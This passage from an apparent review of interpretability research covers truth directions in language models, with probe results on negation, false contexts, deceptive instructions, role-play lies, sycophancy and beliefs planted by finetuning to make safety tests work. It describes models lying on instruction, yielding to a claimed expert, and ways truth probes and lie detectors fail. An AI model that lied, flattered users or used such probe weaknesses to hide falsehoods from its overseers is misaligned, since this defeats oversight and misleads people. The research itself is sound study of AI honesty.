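Suppose again that each activation has two numbers. Without context, the true and false replies give (5, 2) and (2, 2), so v₀ = (3, 0). With context, they give (6, 5) and (3, 2), so v₁ = (3, 3). The dot product is 9 and the lengths are 3 and 4.24, so cos θ = 0.71 and θ is 45°. The squared lengths are 9 and 18, so r = 2, which means the two activations are about 1.4 times as far apart with context as without it.

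In this example, a probe along v₀ would still score the true reply 9 points above the false one, at 15 to 6 without context and 18 to 9 with it. The order reverses only when the angle is greater than 90°. If v₁ were (−3, 3), r would still be 2, but the angle would be 135° and the probe would score the false reply 9 points higher.

In all four models, the angle was near 90° in the early layers and dropped sharply towards the middle. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B reached their lowest angles around layer 15, and the smaller Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B reached theirs between layers 20 and 25. After that, the angle levelled off or rose again, depending on the dataset. The high early angles probably mean little, because truth is hard to read from those layers. The angles in the middle layers suggest that context rotates the vector without reversing it.

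Context usually lengthened the vector, most of all in the middle layers. The effect was modest by the last layer. In Llama, r ranged from 1.01 to 1.34 and was significantly above 1 on seven of eight datasets. In Mistral, it ranged from 0.85 to 1.18.

Adarsh and colleagues compared the relevant passages with five kinds of irrelevant text, from random characters to passages that belonged to other statements. In the two larger models, relevant context generally turned the vector further than irrelevant text did. In the two smaller ones, it mostly made the vector longer instead. The researchers present this as a difference between larger and smaller models, but they tested only two of each, all from different families, so size may not be the reason.

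Passages that contradict what a model knows are the most relevant to this question. The researchers used the ConflictQA dataset, which supplies one passage that agrees with a model's presumed knowledge and one that conflicts with it. The table shows how many more degrees each passage turned the vector in the last layer than irrelevant text did, as a range over the five kinds of irrelevant text.

| Model | Conflicting passage | Agreeing passage |
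|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 to 22.4 | −10.3 to 2.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 12.5 to 16.7 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.8 to 8.5 | −9.1 to −1.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2.0 to 4.9 | −3.1 to 1.7 |

Conflicting passages clearly turned the vector further than agreeing passages did, especially in the larger models. They didn't generally lengthen it more, since r was higher for the agreeing passages in every model except SmolLM.

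These results are less direct evidence about truth than they seem. If every truth label in the data were wrong, v₀ and v₁ would both change sign, but θ and r would stay the same. The two measures therefore describe how context alters the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. A conflicting passage might alter that difference by making one of the two instructions harder to carry out, even if the model's estimate of the statement's truth stays the same.

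The two columns may compare different statements, which adds some doubt. The researchers kept only statements on which a model followed all four instructions, and with context Llama did so for 51% of the conflicting cases and 41% of the agreeing ones. ConflictQA was also designed around larger models, so a "conflicting" passage may contradict something that these models never knew. Changes in angle correlated only weakly with changes in the probabilities the models gave to "True" and "False".

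### What stays readable when a model has orders to lie

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, kept the statements the same and changed the instructions. Models had to label each statement True or False under one of three prompts. The truthful prompt described an honest assistant, the deceptive one a dishonest assistant that must answer incorrectly, and the neutral one did not mention honesty. On simple affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97% under the truthful prompt to 10% under the deceptive one, and that of Gemma 2 9B fell from 98% to 16%. Not every model complied with the deceptive prompt, and a 7B version of Mistral still labeled 92% of the statements correctly.

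Long and colleagues looked for where the change happened using *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. In Llama, the features active under the truthful and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. In Gemma, they diverged later, most strongly around layer 21. The truthful and neutral prompts gave almost the same features throughout Llama, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

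One feature in Llama's layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful prompt, and one in layer 32 was active mostly under the deceptive prompt. A feature that turns on whenever the context calls for falsehood, regardless of the statement, resembles a falsity variable more than a revised set of facts. But the deceptive prompt contained the words "dishonest" and "incorrectly", and a feature that detected such words would behave the same way.

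Under all three prompts, linear probes could still predict the label that the model was supposed to give. At layer 16 of Llama, their accuracy was 83% under the truthful prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one, compared with about 50% in the earliest layers. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps its factual signal when it answers falsely and that later layers only select the opposite word. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this with probes.

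The inference depends on one plane separating the labels under all three prompts, but the researchers trained a separate probe for each prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, the required label is always the reverse of the truth. A probe trained on those labels would do equally well whether the model's truth direction had stayed the same or reversed, because training would set the probe's sign to match. The truth of the statement therefore remains readable only up to a change of sign. To find out whether the sign changed, the researchers could have trained a probe under the truthful prompt and applied it, without refitting, to activations from the deceptive one.

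### Belief, role or broken probe

Lampinen and colleagues applied a fixed direction to a new context, and the positions of true and false claims along it reversed. The most literal interpretation is that Gemma came to represent the claims about chakras as true. Its behaviour fits this interpretation, since it got every chakra question wrong after the conversation. The argument between two copies of the model fits badly, because the model would have had to change what it represented as true with each message.

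There is also evidence that a model can still represent the facts internally when it gives false answers. Many earlier probes failed the role-play tests in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which used three models, including Gemma 3 27B. A new linear probe still separated true answers from false ones when both appeared under the same character's prompt. It was trained on elementary facts, with added examples in which answers conflicted with instructions. The characters came from short prompts, and a long conversation might change more, but the models evidently still represent the facts when they give at least some false answers.

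Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the representations follow the role the model is playing. That would explain why the scores alternated during the argument, why replayed conversations had as much effect as real ones, and why stories had so little. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives this view some support. In Qwen2.5 7B, a probe was fitted on the model's first answer and then frozen, and its output followed whichever answer the model kept after the user spoke again. However, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that the direction for falsehoods widely believed in a character's era was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. A character's beliefs may therefore have their own direction, in which case a reversed truth score does not simply measure those beliefs.

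The probe itself may also have failed. A direction fitted on short prompts can stop tracking truth in a long conversation, as it can on unfamiliar topics and formats. Lampinen and colleagues saw this with Contrast-Consistent Search, the unsupervised method from Burns and colleagues. Of 100 runs, they kept the 70 that classified general questions well in an empty context. After a long conversation, many of these runs did worse than chance on general questions, although Gemma still answered about 95% of the questions correctly. The reversed scores in those runs therefore came from the probe, not from a change in what the model could answer.

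If the probe had simply failed, its scores would more naturally fall near chance than cleanly reverse. A reversal makes sense if the probe relies partly on which answer is likely, because the false answers became the likely ones after the chakras conversation. But likelihood is a less convincing explanation for the main result, because the training data includes opposite-day examples, where false answers are also likely but are still labeled non-factual. A single prompt is a narrow basis for ruling it out, though.

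### A stable truth value with a changing sign

Even a real reversal would be compatible with a falsity variable. Suppose a model represents each statement's truth as t, which is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one in every context. Suppose it also has a falsity variable s, which is 1 in an ordinary context and −1 in a false one. To predict what a text will claim next, the model could use the product t × s, which is 1 for the statements the text is likely to assert.

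| Statement | Context | t | s | t × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | ordinary | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is in France | false | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In an ordinary context, t and t × s are identical, so researchers who fit a probe there can't tell which one it measures. If it measures t × s, the probe will rate "Paris is in Japan" as true once the context is false. The rating reverses only because the model represents the context as false. The value of t stays the same for every statement, even though the model will appear to have revised its facts.

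The variable s could also take values between 1 and −1. With s = 0.2, true and false statements would score 0.2 and −0.2, so the separation would shrink without reversing. In the opposite-day results, the separation shrank after the request, then reversed after the examples.

A linear probe can help show whether t has its own direction. Suppose it doesn't, and the activations contain only s and t × s. A probe with weights a and b would then give true statements a score of a + b in ordinary contexts and −(a + b) in false ones. Both scores can be above the probe's threshold only if the threshold is negative. False statements would score a − b and −(a − b), which can both be below the threshold only if it is positive. No linear probe could therefore recover t in both kinds of context. The direction that Lampinen and colleagues fitted on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together was meant to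 recover t in both. To the extent that it succeeded, Gemma's activations must represent the facts in a way that opposite day doesn't reverse.

The conversations are harder to explain with a single sign, s, for the whole context. A single s would have reversed the scores for general science questions too after the chakras conversation, but those stayed roughly the same. The model would need a separate sign for each subject, which is more complicated than the variable the hypothesis proposes. A defender could still object that a conversation about one doubtful subject is a mild test. None of these experiments gave a model plain falsehoods about many subjects, without any instruction, and then applied a fixed probe to a subject the text had not mentioned.

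## Whether one direction marks falsehood across different kinds of statement

A model that tracks whether its context is false has to work this out from individual statements. This is easy if every false statement shifts the activations in the same direction, because a later layer can take the same measurement for each statement and average the results. If false statements about sums and about capital cities shift the activations in different directions, the layer needs a different measurement for each kind. A single representation that the whole context is false is therefore more plausible if different kinds of false statement share a direction.

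### How the idea of a truth direction arose

Early attempts to read truth from a language model's activations were not very convincing. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to do this, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on statements containing "not". The network might have learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in its training data.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple statements of one kind and tested them on other kinds. They trained some probes only on comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the matching statements with "smaller". In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, these probes correctly classified more than 95% of Spanish–English translations as true or false. Comparisons and translations have little in common, so this is good evidence that one direction marks falsehood in both.

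Negated statements helped Marks and Tegmark separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that completion makes the statement false. For negated translations, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.89. Their likelihood probes tended to do worse than chance on negated statements, so their truth probes must have detected something besides likelihood.

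The *normalised indirect effect* is Marks and Tegmark's measure of how much of the gap between false and true statements steering closes. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) when the model labels statements. The effect of adding the probe direction to the activations for false statements is

(D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises it to 0.45 for the false statements. The effect is then 1.05 / 1.4 = 0.75, so steering closes three quarters of the gap.

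In LLaMA-2-13B, adding negated statements to the training set raised the effect of the mass-mean direction for cities from 0.77 to 0.85. But adding "smaller than" statements to a training set of "larger than" statements lowered the effect from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it made the probe more accurate on translations. Marks and Tegmark could not explain the drop. They used only uncontroversial statements, so their direction could track what people commonly believe instead of what is true.

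### Why the word "not" can reverse a probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the trouble with negation using two directions. They approximated the activation at the end of a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose sign depends on whether the statement is negated.

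| Statement | τ | p | τ·p | Activation minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 | −t_G + t_P |

The product τ·p is the truth value of the statement with "not" left out. It is 1 whenever the city and the country match, so t_P tracks the match, while t_G tracks the truth of the whole sentence.

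A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate t_G from t_P, so its direction is their sum, t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths g and h, a true affirmative statement scores g² + h² along this direction, and a true negated one scores g² − h². False statements get the same scores with the opposite sign.

If g is 2 and h is 1, true statements score 5 when affirmative and 3 when negated, so the probe still works. If g and h are equal, every negated statement scores 0. If g is 1 and h is 2, true negated statements score −3 and false ones score 3, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem, because the contributions of t_P cancel.

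Bürger and colleagues tested this at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B with statements on six topics. Along t_G, true and false statements separated with an AUC of 0.98. When they left one topic at a time out of the training set, their classifier correctly labelled 93.9% of the statements on the missing topic. Ordinary logistic regression, also trained on negated statements, did about as well, at 94.6%. When they added German translations and statements containing "and" or "or", they found no third direction of similar importance.

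The classifier also worked on lies that the model told during role-play. It correctly classified 93.8% of 104 clear-cut replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But in the example that Bürger and colleagues print, the model plays an estate agent, is told in the prompt that a house has termites, and lies by denying that it knows of any. A probe could catch that lie by detecting a conflict with the prompt.

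Bürger and colleagues also found signals specific to one topic. After they removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not work on other topics. A general direction evidently does not contain everything a model represents about truth.

### How the direction changes from layer to layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. Between layers 4 and 10, these probes labelled almost all negated statements backwards. In the middle layers, they began to label negated statements correctly.

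The formula from Bürger and colleagues predicts this sequence. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%, so g² − h² is negative and the probe reverses. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, so the two cancel. In later layers, t_G dominates and the probe transfers.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that what Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 was a temporary stage in the computation. They say that early probes mainly capture polarity (whether a sentence is negated). But these probes separated true affirmative statements from false ones, which polarity alone could not do. It seems more likely that early layers represent whether two things, such as Paris and France, belong together, and that later layers take "not" into account. If so, only t_P is temporary, and the general direction becomes clearer with depth.

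In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the same statements with "not" added. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. The choice of layer may also affect these comparisons between models.

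Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, and 0.5 is only chance level. They also used one layer for each model, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was layer 12, where the two signals roughly cancel. A probe from a later layer might well have succeeded on more topics, so some of the difference between models could come from how early each one processes "not".

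### From sums to cities and from statements to questions

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on single calculations such as "37 + 15 = 52", half of them wrong by at most 10, then tested whether it could separate true from false statements about cities. The test set included negated statements and pairs joined by "and". At layer 25, the probe had an average AUC of 0.96. This is some of the most relevant evidence for the hypothesis, because the training data contained no geography.

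The common direction was much less useful for statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country, then tested it on the same kind of claim about five cities. Its AUC was 0.57, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations contained information about whether the five-city claims were true, but not along the direction that worked for shorter lists. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the poor transfer.

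Transfer also depended on whether the prompt asked if the statement was correct. Probes trained on calculations with two operations transferred weakly to statements about cities when each statement was presented alone, but their average AUC rose to 0.96 when the prompt included the question. For simple statements about cities, the truth direction found with the question was almost perpendicular to the one found without it. A false context normally contains no such question, so the results without it are more relevant to the hypothesis.

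Bao and colleagues tested transfer from simple statements to questions with answers. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, probes trained on the statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. The statement-trained probes were less impressive at filtering the model's own answers to trivia questions, of which 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, which means it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

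Bao and colleagues also used their exam questions for a small test of false context. Some prompts began with five correctly answered examples, and others with two correct answers followed by three wrong ones. The probes performed almost identically in both cases, so the truth of the final answer could still be read along the same direction. They suggest that the probe treats earlier answers only as context.

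This is not evidence against a falsity variable, since the model could represent the falsity of the examples along some other direction. Nobody trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Layer 12 may also be too early for wrong examples to have much effect. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility by citing Halawi and colleagues' finding that early layers are insensitive to wrong examples.

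### Unfamiliar wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the results were to each of ten models using *perplexity*, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the words in the text.

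This experiment, unlike those on transfer, trained a new probe on each altered version of the text and tested it on the same version. A lower AUC therefore means true and false statements were harder to separate along any direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was at least 0.96 for simple statements in their original wording and fell as perplexity rose. It also fell on exam questions that the model could answer correctly in their original wording, so missing knowledge does not explain the decline.

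Some results appear to disagree because the probes measure different things. Adding "not" hardly affected how well a new nonlinear probe could separate true from false statements, because the probe could learn from negated examples. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline, though it is from the same family and of the same size as the models that did best in the test by Bao and colleagues. A model can represent affirmative and negated statements in the same way and still be sensitive to typos.

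The results on translation are harder to reconcile. Haller and colleagues found that translation lowered AUC substantially without measurably raising perplexity, whereas Bürger and colleagues found that accuracy fell by only a few percentage points on German. This is possibly because a native speaker checked the German sentences, while Haller and colleagues relied on machine translation. Translation errors could change whether a statement is true. A typo in the name of a city could do the same.

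A falsity variable that depends on these representations should be easiest to find in false statements with ordinary wording. Clumsily worded false statements might produce a weak signal because the model can't distinguish them from true ones.

### Fictional and invented facts

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) added fictional statements to true and false ones about cities, medicines and word meanings. One example is "Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is correct in a cartoon but does not describe a real place. The study also included statements with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and random vectors that did not come from any text.

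Researchers trained a probe in each of 16 models to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group of statements as true, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many of its classifications changed. If a group is close to the boundary between true and false statements, the probe has to move that boundary to include it.

| Group relabelled as true | Changed verdicts, cities | Changed verdicts, medicines | Changed verdicts, word meanings |
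|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with invented names | 5% | 12% | 41% |
| Fictional statements | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Random vectors | 3% | 4% | 7% |

Fictional statements caused few changes because they form a separate cluster. For cities, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for those with invented names and 2.28 for fictional ones. The low figures in the table show only that a probe can move fiction across the boundary without changing much else, not that models represent fiction as false. Statements with invented names are a bigger problem for probes because they have no truth value but resemble statements that have one.

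In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied what is true within a story, for example that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. In Llama 3.3 70B, their probes transferred well between fictional truths and four other kinds: facts about the world, definitions, logic and ethics.

The two results are compatible. In the formula, fiction can have its own average, μ, while true and false statements within it still differ along t_G. A falsity variable would have a similar effect, because it would shift every statement in a false context, whether true or false. However, the shift for fiction may come from recognisable names such as Gotham City, which a list of false statements about real cities doesn't contain.

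### One direction or many

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) conflicts most with the idea of a common direction. It reports that probes for different tasks point in roughly perpendicular directions. Probes that only combined the directions from other tasks did worse on a new task than probes trained on that task. Poulis and colleagues note that this work concerns the correctness of a model's own answers, whereas theirs concerns statements the model reads.

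Nearly perpendicular probes can still share a common direction. Suppose G is a general truth direction and A and B are signals specific to two tasks, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. If the first probe learns G + 3A and the second learns G + 3B, their cosine similarity is only 1/10, even though both contain G. A combination of other tasks' probes would also do worse on a new task than that task's own probe, because it would lack the signal specific to that task.

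Ying and colleagues propose that general and specific directions coexist. They also argue that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor way to compare probes, because activations vary along relatively few directions and a probe can have large weights where they hardly vary at all. Their alternative takes this variation into account:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. Suppose the probes are (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between the axes. The probes seem almost opposite by ordinary cosine similarity, which is −0.92, but they would give nearly the same scores, as the corrected similarity of 0.995 shows.

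Across pairs of datasets, the corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The high figure is not very surprising, because the corrected measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores match those of a successful probe will also succeed. Still, the comparison shows that nearly perpendicular directions are weak evidence for separate representations of truth.

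Probes trained on the five basic kinds of truth did barely better than chance in two cases, with an AUC of about 0.55. One was sycophancy, in which a model changed its answer to an exam question after a user who claimed expertise gave a different answer. Ying and colleagues count this as a lie. But an expert's opinion is also evidence, so the model may sometimes have come to represent the new answer as correct, and a truth probe would then have no falsehood to detect.

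In the other case, the prompt instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues reversed the labels, so that a false statement counted as honest because the user expected it. A probe for literal truth should then have an AUC near 0, and a probe for whether a statement suits the situation should have one near 1, but the measured AUC was 0.55.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including these two. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction. The probe's direction can't be one for factual truth, because it has to score true statements higher in ordinary text and false ones higher after the dishonest prompt. In the earlier notation for conversations that reverse a truth score, it behaves like t × s, the truth of the statement multiplied by a sign for the context. That would be encouraging for the hypothesis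 if a single direction accounted for the results on every dataset, but the probe may have added together a separate direction for each one.

To show that specific directions exist too, Ying and colleagues removed the general ones from the activations and trained new probes on one kind of statement at a time. The new probes were accurate on their own kind and close to chance on the others. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B along both sorts of direction as it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Steering along specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

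These effects are small, and the general direction's effect has the wrong sign. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. Marks and Tegmark found much larger effects with directions that transferred from cities to translations, but they had asked the model to label statements TRUE or FALSE. A direction might affect that task much more than it affects answering a question or continuing a text.

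### From single statements to a whole context

If different kinds of statement shared one truth direction, a model could easily compute a variable for how false its context is. Suppose each true statement adds 1 along t_G at its final full stop and each false statement adds −1. An attention head that averages over the full stops would get −0.8 after nine false statements and one true one, and 0.8 after nine true statements and one false one. These studies did not look for such a head, and a model could represent the truth of each statement separately without averaging.

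The usual way of finding truth directions would also tend to hide a falsity variable. Bürger and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues both subtracted an average from the activations before fitting their probes. The hypothesis predicts that all the activations in a false context share a shift, and subtracting separate averages for true and false contexts would remove it. The absence of such a shift from these papers is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

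A model without a common direction for single statements could still have a falsity variable. It might detect wrong sums and wrong capitals in different ways, then represent both results along one direction in a later layer. Negation behaves similarly in Llama 3.1 8B, where the direction separating true from false statements is at first opposite for affirmative and negated statements, but the same in later layers. If the common direction appears only in late layers, however, a variable for the whole context would have fewer layers in which to affect the output.

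A falsity variable based on wrong sums may arise too late to switch on the first copying heads, while one based on false capitals could arise in time. At layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for single calculations had an AUC of only about 0.65, although the truth of simple statements about cities was readable from layer 4. In Pythia-6.9B, which has the same number of layers, wrong examples begin to lower accuracy at layer 9. This comparison assumes that the timing is similar in the two models.

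## Whether models keep false material apart when told or trained to accept it

A model that answers as though a false claim were true may have accepted the claim as fact, or it may still represent the claim as false. On one account, context simply changes what a model represents as true, so nothing inside the model should still mark an accepted claim as false. The rival account, that models have a falsity variable, requires some such mark, because a model that represents everything it has read as true cannot work out that its context is false.

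Most of the evidence comes from research into whether beliefs planted in a model are genuine. Researchers want to know this because some of their safety tests work only if the model believes something untrue, such as that nobody is testing it.

### How deep a planted belief goes

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured what the researchers call *belief depth*, the extent to which a planted claim behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some contradicted basic knowledge (for example, that gravity follows an inverse cube law), some were plausible-sounding technical errors, and the rest were false accounts of events from just before or after the end of the model's training data.

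Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of planting a claim in a model. The first was prompting, for which they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and kept the set that worked best. The second was direct editing with a method called AlphaEdit, which changes the model's weights to replace one association with another. The third was *synthetic document finetuning*, in which they trained the target model further on articles, textbook passages and papers that another model had written as if the claim were true. They used 40,000 of these documents per claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

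One of the false claims was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model for work that depends indirectly on the claim, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model to answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. They also used linear probes to test whether the model represented the claim the way it represents true statements.

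Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompted and finetuned models both used the planted claims in related tasks, though less often when those claims were blatantly false. Under pressure, the prompted models often abandoned the planted claims, while the finetuned models mostly kept them and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Letting a finetuned Qwen3 32B reason longer before answering made almost no difference.

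Prompted models abandon the planted claim under pressure, which shows that they keep their original knowledge and can return to it. This is weaker evidence that they mark the claim as false. The prompt that plants the claim and the request to answer from common sense are both instructions, so a model might just follow whichever came last.

Asking a model to find errors is more informative, because the model has to pick out the false claim itself. One finetuned model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In this case, at least, finetuning had not removed the model's knowledge that the law was false.

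### What probes show about accepted claims

Slocum and colleagues first trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge questions, using activations from layer 35 of the 70B model. They counted a planted claim as believed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. By this standard, both prompting and finetuning made the model believe most of the planted claims, with the most blatantly false ones as exceptions. The ordinary probes therefore gave little sign that the model still represented a prompted claim as false.

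This resembles the reversals Lampinen and colleagues saw during conversations, and it is ambiguous in the same way. The model may have accepted the claim, or the probe may have tracked what the prompt would assert.

A second experiment helps separate these possibilities. The researchers planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects with no planted claims. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Because the training data included planted falsehoods labelled as false, the probe had to use a direction that planting does not reverse. The planted true claims prevented it from just detecting which claims the researchers had planted.

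These *adversarial probes* identified most of the false claims, regardless of how they were planted. But no linear probe of this kind could distinguish the most plausible finetuned claims from real knowledge. These were all of the claims about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about events before.

Both the pressure tests and the adversarial probes distinguished prompted claims from genuine knowledge. Finetuned claims passed the pressure tests much more often, but most still failed the adversarial probes. Prompting and finetuning therefore differ less in the model's activations than in its behaviour.

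However, the adversarial probes may not detect disbelief. When the researchers examined one with a sparse autoencoder, they found features for truth and falsehood, but also one for hypothetical scenarios and one for how normal something seems. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe could rely on that difference. The feature for hypothetical scenarios fits the hypothesis better, because it would let a model use a claim without treating it as fact. But the experiment tested individual claims, not whole contexts.

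### Words for falsehood in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for words about falsehood in the model's activations instead of training a probe. They used the *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens. For a given layer, they fitted a matrix J that estimates how the layer's activation h affects the vector after the last layer. They decoded J·h into scores for every token in the vocabulary and measured how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. They included Chinese equivalents because their main model was Alibaba's Qwen3 8B.

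Although this method starts from words, it also gives directions. If u is the vector that the output step uses to score a word, then, leaving normalisation aside,

u · (J h) = (Jᵀu) · h

The word "false" therefore has a fixed direction, Jᵀu, in that layer. Researchers can find it without choosing any true or false statements.

Sutradhar and Roger put a false claim inside a tag at the start of the prompt, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They then had the original Qwen model process an answer that treated the claim as true. These answers came from a specially trained model because the original rarely asserted such claims as its own knowledge. Words for falsehood appeared in the original model's middle layers at well above their level when the prompt contained no claim. The results were similar when the researchers took readings from the prompt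 alone, so the signal did not depend on the borrowed answer.

This is close to the evidence needed to show a falsity variable. The signal appears in an ordinary model, and the words that reveal it are specific to falsehood, so surprise is a less natural explanation. But each prompt contained one false claim, and the answers kept returning to it. The signal might concern only that claim and disappear once the text changes subject.

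Sutradhar and Roger wanted to remove the signal, so they finetuned the model on synthetic documents about 1,025 claims, placing each document after a tag that contained its claim. They included some documents about true claims because they thought the model might otherwise learn to treat the tag as a sign that false text follows.

After this training, the model showed no more signs of falsehood when it read a new false claim in the tag than when it read a true one. Behaviour also changed in a separate series of training runs. On simple questions, the original model treated a new claim as true without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

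The model had never seen the new claims in training, so it can't have learned to accept them one by one, and the training must have changed something more general about how it processes claims inside the tag. When the researchers put false statements in the prompt without the tag, the signs of falsehood were weaker than in the original model. With the tag, they were close to zero. These results fit a general control over whether claims register as false, but they also fit a change that only stops the model from forming words for falsehood.

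The missing signal also doesn't prove belief. Sutradhar and Roger fitted their lens on the original model, and training could have moved the signal to directions the lens doesn't read. The trained model gave up its claims under challenge more readily than models finetuned on a single claim did, so something still separated the prompted claims from firm knowledge, even though the lens no longer detected it.

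Finetuning a model to accept one claim may affect how it represents truth more broadly. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports a small experiment with 40 plainly true or false statements. The table gives the average probability that the statements are true, as estimated by a probe on Llama 3 8B after further training on different material.

| Further training on | True statements | False statements |
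|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| False advice about baking cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| A made-up dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| The claim that sums give different results in different places | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Conversations about booking flights | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Genuine mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Training on falsehoods lowered the scores of true statements about other subjects, as would be expected if the training shifted a general variable. However, training on genuine mathematics problems had a similar effect. In the 3B version of the model, the scores of true statements hardly changed and those of false statements rose. These results fit a loss of precision after unfamiliar training better than a general shift towards falsity.

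### Playing a character and changing the facts

Models also state falsehoods fluently when role-playing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B in the roles of 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that people of the time believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light waves. On the same topics, they wrote another 120 false statements that the character would have rejected.

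The researchers measured the results with truth probes, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They gave some models only a prompt or examples of the character's answers, and finetuned others on 300 questions answered in character. They also used a longer procedure called Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

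For comparison, the researchers studied models finetuned on bad medical advice to examine *emergent misalignment*, in which finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave in many other areas. They also challenged the models' false claims by saying that many experts disagreed, and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims.

| Training | Change in truth score, Llama | Change in truth score, Qwen | Llama defends the claim | Llama reasons from the claim |
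|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play examples | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14% | 35% |
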